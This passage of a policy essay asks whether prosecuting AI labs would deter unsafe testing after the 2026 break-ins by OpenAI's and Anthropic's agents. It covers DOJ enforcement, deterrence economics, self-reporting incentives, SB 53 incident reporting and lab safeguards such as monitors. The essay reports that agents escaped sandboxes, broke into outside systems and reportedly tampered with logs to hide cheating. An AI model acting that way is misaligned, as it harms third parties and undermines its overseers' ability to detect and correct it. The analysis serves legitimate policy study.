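It is less clear whether corporate enforcement as a whole has collapsed. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports Public Citizen's estimate that the administration cancelled at least 162 enforcement actions against companies in its first year and halted 14 more. But the group's list mixes civil cases, such as a hiring-discrimination suit against SpaceX, with criminal ones. Gibson Dunn concluded that the number of corporate cases resolved in 2025 was not dramatically different from earlier years, although it fell from 104 to 74 and the money recovered fell from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion.

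The Wall Street Journal counted 12 corporate guilty pleas and at least six DPAs in roughly the first half of 2026, according to Common Dreams. Paul Weiss counted 21 pleas and three DPAs in all of 2025. If the two counts use similar definitions, prosecutors are charging companies at a faster rate than in 2025. But the Journal also found cases, including those of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and the medical company Abbott Laboratories, in which the department charged nobody even though prosecutors thought executives or managers had been involved.

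Large settlements usually go through the department's Fraud Section, whose 2025 record is probably the best indication of what a lab could expect. The section brought 15 corporate cases that year, according to JD Supra's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section’s 2025 Year in Review*. Three were indictments, two were guilty pleas, and the other ten were deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and declinations.

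A convicted company may later be pardoned. In March 2025, Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, which had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering and been fined $100 million. Claypool believes this was the first presidential pardon of a company. Trump also commuted the sentence of Ozy Media, a company convicted of fraud along with its chief executive.

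Clemency gives a well-connected company one more way to avoid punishment. Two such cases are too few to predict how Trump would treat a lab, and executives at several labs have publicly disagreed with his administration. A president can pardon only federal crimes, so he could not pardon a company convicted in a California court, as PG&E was.

Senator Hawley questioned Kash Patel, the FBI director, about the break-ins at a hearing in September 2026. Patel said the bureau should use its resources to pursue people who created models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", Tucker reported. He added that it could not punish people who had built something lawfully if a criminal then altered it. That is a reasonable answer about criminals misusing a model, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had caused the break-ins, and no outsider had altered anything. Patel did not make clear whether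 he would investigate a lab for recklessness, though his emphasis on intention suggests that he would not.

Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was more open to a case. According to Tucker, Blanche promised to investigate anyone in the AI business who broke criminal law, although the department did not intend to regulate the industry. That promise applies only if the labs have broken criminal law, which is the point in dispute. Sid Mody, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the department, thought the government's approach could still go "a bunch of different ways".

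### Whether anyone is investigating a lab

No criminal investigation of a lab over the break-ins is publicly known, and the FBI had announced none by 24 September. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because federal grand juries work in secret and the FBI rarely confirms investigations. A company may disclose a subpoena to its investors long before prosecutors say anything publicly.

State officials have been more active, though mainly through civil law. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to Sam Altman in August told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking probe*). After such a letter, anyone at the company who destroyed relevant messages would find it hard to claim innocence. California's attorney general then sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking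 Risks*). When he sued in November, he accused the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

A civil suit can lead to a criminal case. California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal messages, and those messages might contain the evidence of intent that prosecutors now lack. A district attorney could then use that evidence under section 502 without asking the Justice Department. A county prosecutor has already convicted PG&E, one of the state's largest companies, though in that case 84 people had died.

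Without such a message, a federal charge against a lab over the 2026 break-ins is very unlikely under the present administration. The department has other priorities, the FBI director wants to pursue people who intend to commit crimes, and no company is known to have faced a CFAA charge for an intrusion its employees did not intend. If prosecutors brought a case, it would most likely end in a DPA or NPA with the company, and probably without charges against any employee.

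The labs cannot rely on this indefinitely. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so they could charge someone over the Hugging Face attack until July 2031. The next president takes office in January 2029, and a new attorney general would have two and a half years to re-examine the evidence.

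## Whether criminal penalties change how companies behave

A small chance of prosecution can still deter a company if a conviction would do it enough harm. In "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh likely gains and losses like anyone else. He later said the idea came to him when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to decide where to park. He weighed the price of a car park against the chance of a ticket and the likely fine, then parked illegally on the street.

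In the simplest form of Becker's model, a penalty deters an offence when *p* × *f* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *f* is the offender's total loss from being punished, and *g* is the gain from offending. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a $50 ticket has an expected cost of $5, so it will not deter a driver who would save $8 by parking illegally instead of using a car park.

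The simple model of deterrence multiplies the chance of conviction (*p*) by the fine (*f*), which assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Doubling the fine while halving the chance of conviction leaves *p* × *f* unchanged, but it weakens the deterrent for someone who enjoys taking risks. People who found AI companies are probably more comfortable with risk than most, so the chance of conviction would probably matter more to them than the size of the fine.

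### What a fine could cost a lab

The federal fines statute, part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, normally limits the fine for a company convicted of a felony to $500,000. Prosecutors can instead ask for up to twice what anyone gained from the offence or twice what the victims lost, whichever is greater. A judge can refuse if calculating that amount would complicate or prolong sentencing too much.

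Prosecutors would also have to prove to a jury the gain or loss used to set the fine. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), a judge had fined a gas company $6 million for storing mercury without a permit, based on his own view of how many days the offence had lasted. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum fine. A lab's victim would therefore need good records of its losses. The lab's gain would be even harder to prove, because nobody can say exactly how much a company earned by skipping a check.

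Suppose a lab's agent breaks into a company that then loses $20 million, and prosecutors can prove the loss. The maximum fine is $40 million. A lab with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the third-quarter figure in Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026, takes in that much in about five hours. If the chance of conviction after a break-in is 10 per cent, a high estimate under present law, the expected fine is $4 million, or about half an hour's revenue.

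Suppose the lab could have prevented the break-in by delaying a new model for a month to rebuild its sandbox. It would still sell its existing models during that month, so it would lose only the extra revenue from the new one. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5 per cent, the delay would cost about $283 million, some 70 times the expected fine. Even if conviction were certain, it would cost the lab only a seventh as much as the delay.

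The fine looks more useful against failures that are cheaper to prevent. A lab setting up a test doesn't know whether a break-in will happen. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected fine falls from $4 million to $40,000. That is still a good reason to pay an engineer for a day to check every route to the internet, but a weaker reason to run monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of monitors at roughly 20 per cent of the cost of the computing they watch, so monitoring a test that uses $1 million of computing would cost about $200,000.

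Judges have some room to take a lab's wealth into account. Under another section of the U.S. Code, they must consider the size of a convicted company, what it did to discipline those responsible, and whether it can pass the fine on to its customers. Those factors could move a rich lab's fine towards the maximum, but not above it.

### Costs beyond the fine

A conviction can cost a company far more than the fine. The table continues the example, again with a 10 per cent chance of conviction. The size of each cost except the fine is an assumption, chosen to show which costs could matter.

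| Consequence of a conviction | Assumed cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine at the legal maximum | $40 million | $4 million |
| Outside monitor and required reforms | $100 million | $10 million |
| Loss of $500 million a year in government contracts for three years | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| A 1 per cent fall in the value of a lab worth $500 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |

The rows should not all be added together, because a lab's share price would already reflect the contracts investors expected it to lose. The first three total $164 million, less than the $283 million cost of the delay. The fall in value alone would exceed that cost, so whether the losses outweigh the delay depends largely on how investors would react.

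Investors in listed companies have reacted much more strongly to some offences than to others. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated in 2008 that the damage to reputation cost the companies more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of companies that had broken environmental laws, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that the companies lost market value about equal to their legal penalties. The likely reason for the difference is that false accounts hurt people who do business with the company, while pollution mostly hurts strangers.

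Hugging Face had some connection to OpenAI, but the attack was more like pollution than false accounting. On that evidence, investors might care little about a $40 million fine. They would worry more if the attack made customers afraid to let the lab's agents into their own systems. A lab preparing to list its shares would have a further reason to avoid charges, since it would have to disclose a serious criminal case to investors while trying to sell them shares.

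The harm of a prison sentence is hard to quantify. A company can pay an executive's legal bills and often his fine, but it cannot serve his sentence. Prison also threatens the person who makes the decision, whereas shareholders bear the company's fine. A head of testing who saves a month by ignoring a warning may be promoted, and may have left by the time the company pays the fine.

However, a lab would probably escape the most serious of these consequences, because prosecutors would likely offer it a deferred prosecution agreement and charge no employees. If its lawyers expect that, they will advise it to plan for a penalty, some compliance work and a few weeks of bad press.

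### Evidence from other industries

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. In Becker's model, by contrast, the chance and the size of a punishment are interchangeable, at least for someone indifferent to risk. Nagin also found little evidence that lengthening already long prison terms prevents enough crime to justify the cost. Most of the studies concerned policing and street crime, however, and severity may matter more to companies than to street offenders because companies have lawyers who can look up the maximum penalty.

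The main attempt to answer the question for companies began with *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review that sought every usable study of how laws, punishments and regulators affect corporate offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up article, pooled the results, combining 80 estimates from 58 studies. It grouped them by what the government had done: passed a law, imposed punishments, used regulatory methods such as inspections, or mixed several approaches.

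Regulatory policy was the only single approach with a statistically significant deterrent effect. Laws alone and punishments alone had no statistically significant effect. Combinations of approaches did work, and Schell-Busey and colleagues compared the best strategy to "responsive regulation", in which officials first advise and persuade a company, then impose heavier penalties if it doesn't comply.

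This evidence is discouraging for anyone who hopes that prosecutions alone would make labs careful, but it does not prove that prosecutions are useless. The studies defined corporate crime in different ways, as the researchers acknowledged, and few had a good comparison group. Braithwaite, the Australian criminologist who developed responsive regulation, praised the work as long overdue in his reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), but saw limits in most of its tests. A mixture of measures that works may also need a credible criminal penalty as its most severe sanction, even if officials rarely use it.

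Individual studies of inspections are more persuasive because some were close to experiments. California's workplace safety agency used to choose at random some of the high-hazard workplaces it inspected. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces it had not picked. In 2012 they reported that injury rates fell 9.4 per cent further at the inspected workplaces and injury costs fell 26 per cent further, with no detectable job losses.

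Penalties may make safety inspections more effective, but not reliably. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found that federal inspections that ended in a penalty cut injuries by about 19 per cent in the early 1980s, 11 per cent around 1990 and 1 per cent by the mid-1990s.

In environmental enforcement, fining one company can also influence others. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year, and that it affected other mills almost as strongly as the mill that paid. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

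That result is the best support for making an example of one lab, which Michael Zweiback suggests the Justice Department might do. But the mills had to measure their own discharges and report them regularly, so a manager who saw a neighbouring mill fined knew that officials would see his violations too. Labs can't be certain that officials will learn of theirs. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions, and the public learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic searched its own logs.

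Publicity can have a similar effect. From 2009, the federal workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. A 2020 study by Johnson compared the areas around employers just above and just below that cut-off. It reported that a single press release improved other employers' compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. These employers were reacting to embarrassment in their local area and industry, not to a conviction.

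Evidence on what companies do after a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is much poorer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department could not measure whether these agreements helped reduce corporate crime. Public Citizen counted 38 companies that faced a new case after an agreement, which shows that some reoffend but not whether they would have behaved worse without one. Testing that would require comparing them with similar companies that prosecutors had left alone, which is difficult because prosecutors do not choose companies at random.

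Some people obey the law without the threat of punishment. In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business students stories about managers tempted to fix prices, pay bribes, falsify sales figures or break pollution limits, and asked how likely they would be to commit the offence themselves. The threat of punishment made a difference mainly to students who did not think the act was very wrong. If lab staff are similar, the threat of prosecution would most influence managers who see a break-in during testing as a minor side effect of research.

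### What the labs changed without a prosecution

No lab had faced charges by early December 2026, but the labs had already made changes that cost far more than $4 million. Experts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) said the computing OpenAI used just to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

| When | Change | What led to it, by the lab's account or press reports |
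|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack and signs that a new model, Astra, could be dangerously good at hacking |
| August | OpenAI requires stronger sandboxes and extends its monitoring | The same |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further incidents |
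| October | OpenAI resumes frontier training with no internet access | Further incidents |
| October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in its internal evaluations | Unintended actions by Claude on real websites |
| October to November | Both labs give outside assessors access to their work | A wish for independent checks |
| November | Anthropic delays the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher safety standard; Anthropic says there was no incident |

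The August changes addressed much of what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every training run and evaluation in which models above a certain level of ability use tools. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let a test continue after the alert of 27 June would have had to justify that decision.

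The October ban on internet access is simpler and probably easier to enforce. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) connects the ban to a series of incidents. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI added a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Anthropic announced its suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The same month, it gave METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and in November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other assessors. These arrangements are somewhat like the use of a monitor in a deferred prosecution agreement, except that the labs chose the assessors and set the terms.

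It is hard to know why the labs did all this. Forlini reports that OpenAI told journalists its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had shown how urgent they were. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said on 7 August it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so its own safety policy required it to slow the model's development. Some of the delay would therefore have happened even if no agent had escaped.

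Altman gave the attack more weight, calling it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and saying it had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the attack prompted the first pause and Astra's abilities determined how strict the new rules had to be.

OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the attack, before the fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August. It barred internet access in October, before California sued. The first step therefore can't have been a response to the letter, nor the second a response to the lawsuit. But OpenAI's lawyers would have expected lawsuits from the day it named itself as the attacker, and commentators were already discussing the CFAA. No lab has said that it acted from fear of prosecution, though a lab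 that did would have good reason not to say so.

Apart from the labs' own concern, publicity is the strongest explanation for their behaviour. Anthropic searched its test runs after OpenAI's announcement, much as employers improved their own practices after reading that a neighbouring firm had been penalised. By September, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might agree a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents escaping. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training could have freed some of that capacity, so it may have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared.

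Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain by outside pressure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company acted to improve its model's security and the quality of its alignment. One reader of the post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for other work. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the company's plans.

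The changes show that labs can respond quickly and at great expense without a prosecution. But they came after the harm that deterrence is meant to prevent. The CFAA, negligence law and the risk of embarrassment all existed in June, when OpenAI was running hacking tests without using monitors it already had. Either the people in charge thought a break-in was too unlikely to worry about, or they did not think about it. A higher penalty would have had little effect on them unless something had first made them take the risk seriously. Since July, labs have not had that excuse, so the threat of prosecution should deter them more than it did in June, at least while the incidents are recent.

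### Competition between labs

In Becker's model, a competitor raises *g*, the gain from offending. A lab that spends a month improving its sandbox loses sales and may lose its lead. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. According to Axios, the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone.

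Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, two labs each decide whether to test carefully or hurry. The figures are invented profits in millions of dollars, with lab A's first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 100, 100 | 30, 130 |
| Lab A hurries | 130, 30 | 60, 60 |

Lab A and lab B each earn $30 million more by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both therefore hurry and earn $60 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had been careful.

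A penalty changes the result if its expected cost to a lab that hurries is more than $30 million. Being careful is then the better choice for each lab whatever the other does, so both earn $100 million and neither pays the penalty. If the chance of conviction is 10 per cent, a conviction would have to cost the lab more than $300 million, which is seven and a half times the $40 million maximum fine in the earlier example. The fine would not be enough unless a conviction also brought other costs or was much more likely.

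This may be why some labs are asking for rules that would bind them. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report on an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the two argued that shared safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. They also said that OpenAI's September pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government interventions that "shift incentives". None of this is a request for criminal penalties, and a company can sincerely want its rivals regulated while hoping the rules suit its own methods.

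Amodei wants regulation in addition to ordinary liability for harm, and disagrees that liability alone can ensure safety (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees because he thinks the incentives that liability creates do not match the risk.

The labs' conduct suggests that the dilemma is less strict than it appears in the table. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in August while Anthropic was saying that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed its safeguards. Three months later Anthropic delayed its next model, although Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies evidently thought they could survive a few weeks' delay even if no law held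 back the other.

Competition can even reward labs for being careful. Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Customers could apply similar pressure by avoiding labs whose agents misbehave. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough, since Anthropic also speeds up the race by taking part in it.

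A penalty would ease competitive pressure only if every serious competitor expected to face it. If prosecutors charged one lab and ignored similar conduct at three others, the first would fall behind and the rest might conclude that it had been unlucky. American prosecutors also have little power over labs in China, so a penalty that forced American labs to stop for a year could erase their lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. This objection is much weaker against a penalty for leaving a connection unchecked, because a lab can check one in a day.

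## Whether the threat of prosecution would reduce disclosure and safety testing

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from the labs whose agents carried them out. Anthropic found its first three by searching its own logs. A lab that feared charges might never run such a search. It might also keep fewer logs, let lawyers remove details from its incident reports, or run fewer offensive-capability tests.

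### Why a company might avoid looking

"The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability" (1994), by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, describes the general problem under strict liability, where a company is guilty of its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. If the company spends more on detecting crimes, employees commit fewer because they are more likely to get caught. But the company also uncovers evidence that prosecutors can use against it for the crimes that still happen.

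In Becker's model, the expected penalty for one crime is *p* × *f*, where *p* is the probability of punishment and *f* is the fine. A company whose employees commit *n* crimes can therefore expect to pay *n* × *p* × *f*. Looking for crimes lowers *n* but raises *p*. If *n* × *p* rises as a result, the company can expect to pay less by not looking.

Suppose Congress made labs guilty of every break-in by their agents, whatever their staff knew or intended. A lab would then have to decide whether to search its logs. If it did, its staff would fix some faults and prevent two break-ins a year, but the search would leave records that prosecutors could subpoena. The figures in the table are invented.

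| What the lab does | Break-ins | Chance that prosecutors learn of each | Cost of each one they learn of | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not search | 10 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Searches and keeps quiet | 8 | 25% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Searches, reports, and gets 75% off the penalty | 8 | 100% | $2.5 million | $20 million |
| Searches, reports, and only has to compensate victims | 8 | 100% | $1 million | $8 million |

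A 75 per cent discount on the penalty isn't enough, because a lab that searches and discloses would pay a quarter of the penalty for every break-in instead of the full penalty for a quarter of them. The lab would search only if prosecutors dropped the penalty almost entirely. Raising the penalty would not help, since a lab that searched and kept quiet would still expect to pay twice as much as one that never searched.

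Arlen's problem is much milder under the CFAA, which requires that someone intended the access. Searching old logs cannot make an employee guilty of a break-in that is already over. Nor does an employee commit a crime by watching a test live, seeing an agent enter a stranger's computer and stopping it. What the lab learns could count against it if it runs another test, unless it fixes the fault first. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence might also avoid the worst of the problem, because a court could treat searching the logs as one of the reasonable steps the offence requires.

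### Whether labs would test less

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, warned that the CFAA could discourage people from probing AI systems for weaknesses, because in some parts of the United States they might face charges just for breaking a website's terms of service. But that warning concerns researchers who deliberately test other people's systems. A lab testing its own model inside its own sandbox needs nobody's permission and breaks no hacking law if the model stays there.

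Prosecutors would therefore object to how a lab ran a test, and the lab could reduce its risk of prosecution by running the test more carefully. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August took a similar position. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that they asked the company to stop only its tests of advanced hacking, and only until it could show it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

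However, no lab can guarantee a perfect sandbox, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise leaving the attack filters on during tests. That would make an escape less dangerous, but the lab could then underestimate what its model can do and release it with weak safeguards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reduces this risk a little by requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but each developer still decides how demanding its tests are.

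### What a lab risks by keeping quiet

OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, because Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring had caught it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had told law enforcement. In late July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI might have hidden that its agents were responsible, since Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI told it. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed a break-in, so they could not have reported one.

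Lying about an incident can itself be a crime, and a jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstruction for concealing one. Offences that cover concealment give labs a strong reason to tell the truth about what they know and to keep their records. They have much less effect on a lab that chooses not to investigate, because it has nothing to conceal.

Employees may disclose problems even if their company stays silent. Senate Bill 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the bill itself. The largest developers must also give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee worried about a smaller break-in that endangered no lives and did not breach the bill would have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

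Investigators can also make employees more cautious about putting concerns in writing. In August, Alabama's attorney general demanded the names of everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any OpenAI model test. The state was probably looking for witnesses, and the attorneys general had already asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. Still, an engineer who expects his name to end up in a state's files may raise a problem in person rather than in writing. That would make a later prosecution harder and the warning easier for a manager to forget.

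### Credit for self-reporting

Since 10 March 2026, the Justice Department has had a single self-disclosure policy for all corporate crime except antitrust offences under the Sherman Act, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A company that reports itself, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can avoid charges. It must still give up its profits from the offence and compensate victims, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

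A disclosure must meet five conditions to count as voluntary. The table applies them to the two labs that published most, assuming prosecutors had found a crime to charge.

| Condition | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, July disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported to the department in good faith | Possibly: OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement | Unclear from its public account |
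| The department did not already know | Doubtful: Hugging Face had reported the attack, though not who was behind it | Probably met |
| The company had no earlier duty to tell the department | Probably met | Probably met |
| No exposure or investigation was imminent | Doubtful: the victim had gone public and was investigating | Probably met: nobody had yet linked Anthropic to a break-in |
| The company reported reasonably promptly | Met, if it told the department when it told the public, a day after making the link | Met, if it told the department when it told the public |

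OpenAI would probably not have qualified for a declination (a decision not to prosecute) because its victim reported first. It could instead have sought the policy's "near miss" terms, which the law firm A&O Shearman summarises as a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and a 50 to 75 per cent reduction in the penalty. Anthropic had a better chance of a declination, provided it went to the department before any of the victims it had notified did.

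Publishing a blog post does not count as reporting to the Justice Department, but a company that reports in good faith to the wrong part of the department still gets credit, according to Bennett's *One Policy For All* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) reports that some disclosures to other agencies may also count. If an employee raises a concern internally and also goes to the department, the company has 120 days after the internal complaint to make its own report.

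Prosecutors can withhold a declination if the misconduct was especially serious, widespread or harmful, or if the company has a relevant criminal record. Several break-ins that never led to a criminal case would not count as such a record. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the involvement of senior executives no longer counts against a company, and prosecutors may grant a declination even when there are aggravating factors.

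These terms are generous enough to reverse the incentive in Arlen's model, at least for a lab that reports before its victim does. But the policy protects only companies, not the engineers who know what happened, and a company gets credit partly for identifying those engineers. A declination also does not bind a California district attorney.

Leniency for voluntary reporting may matter little for most of the 2026 incidents, because the labs probably committed no federal crime. A lawyer who believes that would see a report to prosecutors as an invitation to investigate. Leniency would matter much more if Congress created an offence based on recklessness. If Congress also required labs to report incidents to the Justice Department, the reports would no longer be voluntary, and the department would have to change its policy to keep rewarding labs for making them.

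### What labs had to report in 2026

Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

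- theft of, tampering with, or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

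The Hugging Face attack could fit only the fourth. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the law excludes deception only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion might not apply, but they doubt that the agents' conduct was clearly deceptive. They doubt even more that an attack with no injuries and limited losses showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Laws in New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically, so they have the same gap.

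The case for a duty to report grew stronger after Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. Chris Painter of METR told senators that the agents had interfered with logs to hide their cheating. In August OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents without proper safeguards could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California could argue that this amounts to a materially higher risk. OpenAI could reply that finding out what a model can already do does not itself make a catastrophe more likely.

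Even a required report might contain little detail. It must give the incident's date, a short description of it, the reasons it qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation.

The reports are confidential, but this would not reassure a lab afraid of prosecution, because the law does not necessarily keep them from prosecutors. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the state will begin publishing its own summary reports in 2027. However, the attorney general may pass the confidential reports to the federal government and other state agencies, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

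The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI signed, extends this to serious cybersecurity breaches. It is unclear whether either would apply to a research model that a company never meant to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

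### What OpenAI told investigators

In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's first announcement had left open, including how it detected the attack and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI's August report answered those two questions and gave a detailed timeline of what the agents did. It was much less specific about people. For example, it disclosed that a team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, but not who heard about it or why testing continued. Security engineers can learn a lot from such a report, but it leaves out most of what a prosecutor would want to know.

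California opened a formal investigation in August and demanded more information in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its November lawsuit, the state complains about the redacted messages and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this allegation, which the state has not proved, is true, OpenAI was more willing to publish its own account than to let the state check it against internal records.

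Publishing also gave investigators material to cite. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena No. 26-0007* (2026) defined the July intrusion by referring to OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's report. Two other requests cite the post in footnotes, according to The Next Web. Arnold and Llerena had predicted that, while reporting stayed voluntary, companies that offered more information would face more scrutiny. California has sued OpenAI but not Google or Meta, which published much less, though OpenAI's agents also carried out the best-documented attack.

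So far, the labs have continued to disclose incidents. OpenAI published its fullest account three weeks after the attorneys general threatened legal action, and Anthropic disclosed further incidents in September and October. This is some evidence against the objection, although nobody outside the labs knows what they left out, and the threats they faced were mostly civil. A grand jury investigation of named employees might discourage disclosure more.

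### Protections in aviation and security research

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

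NASA removes names from the reports before sharing what they contain, except for reports of crimes, which it sends to the Justice Department with the names attached. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, provided it was inadvertent and the person had no other violation in the past five years.

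A similar reporting system for AI could protect an engineer who left a connection open by mistake. It would not protect a head of testing who did so knowingly, and it would be less useful once an agent had done serious harm. The FAA's waiver excludes accidents, which it defines as events involving a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. A comparable rule for AI might protect someone whose agent copied a few files but not someone whose agent shut down a hospital ward. The FAA waives only its own penalties, not criminal charges, so a system modelled on it would help labs learn from one another's mistakes without shielding anyone from prosecution.

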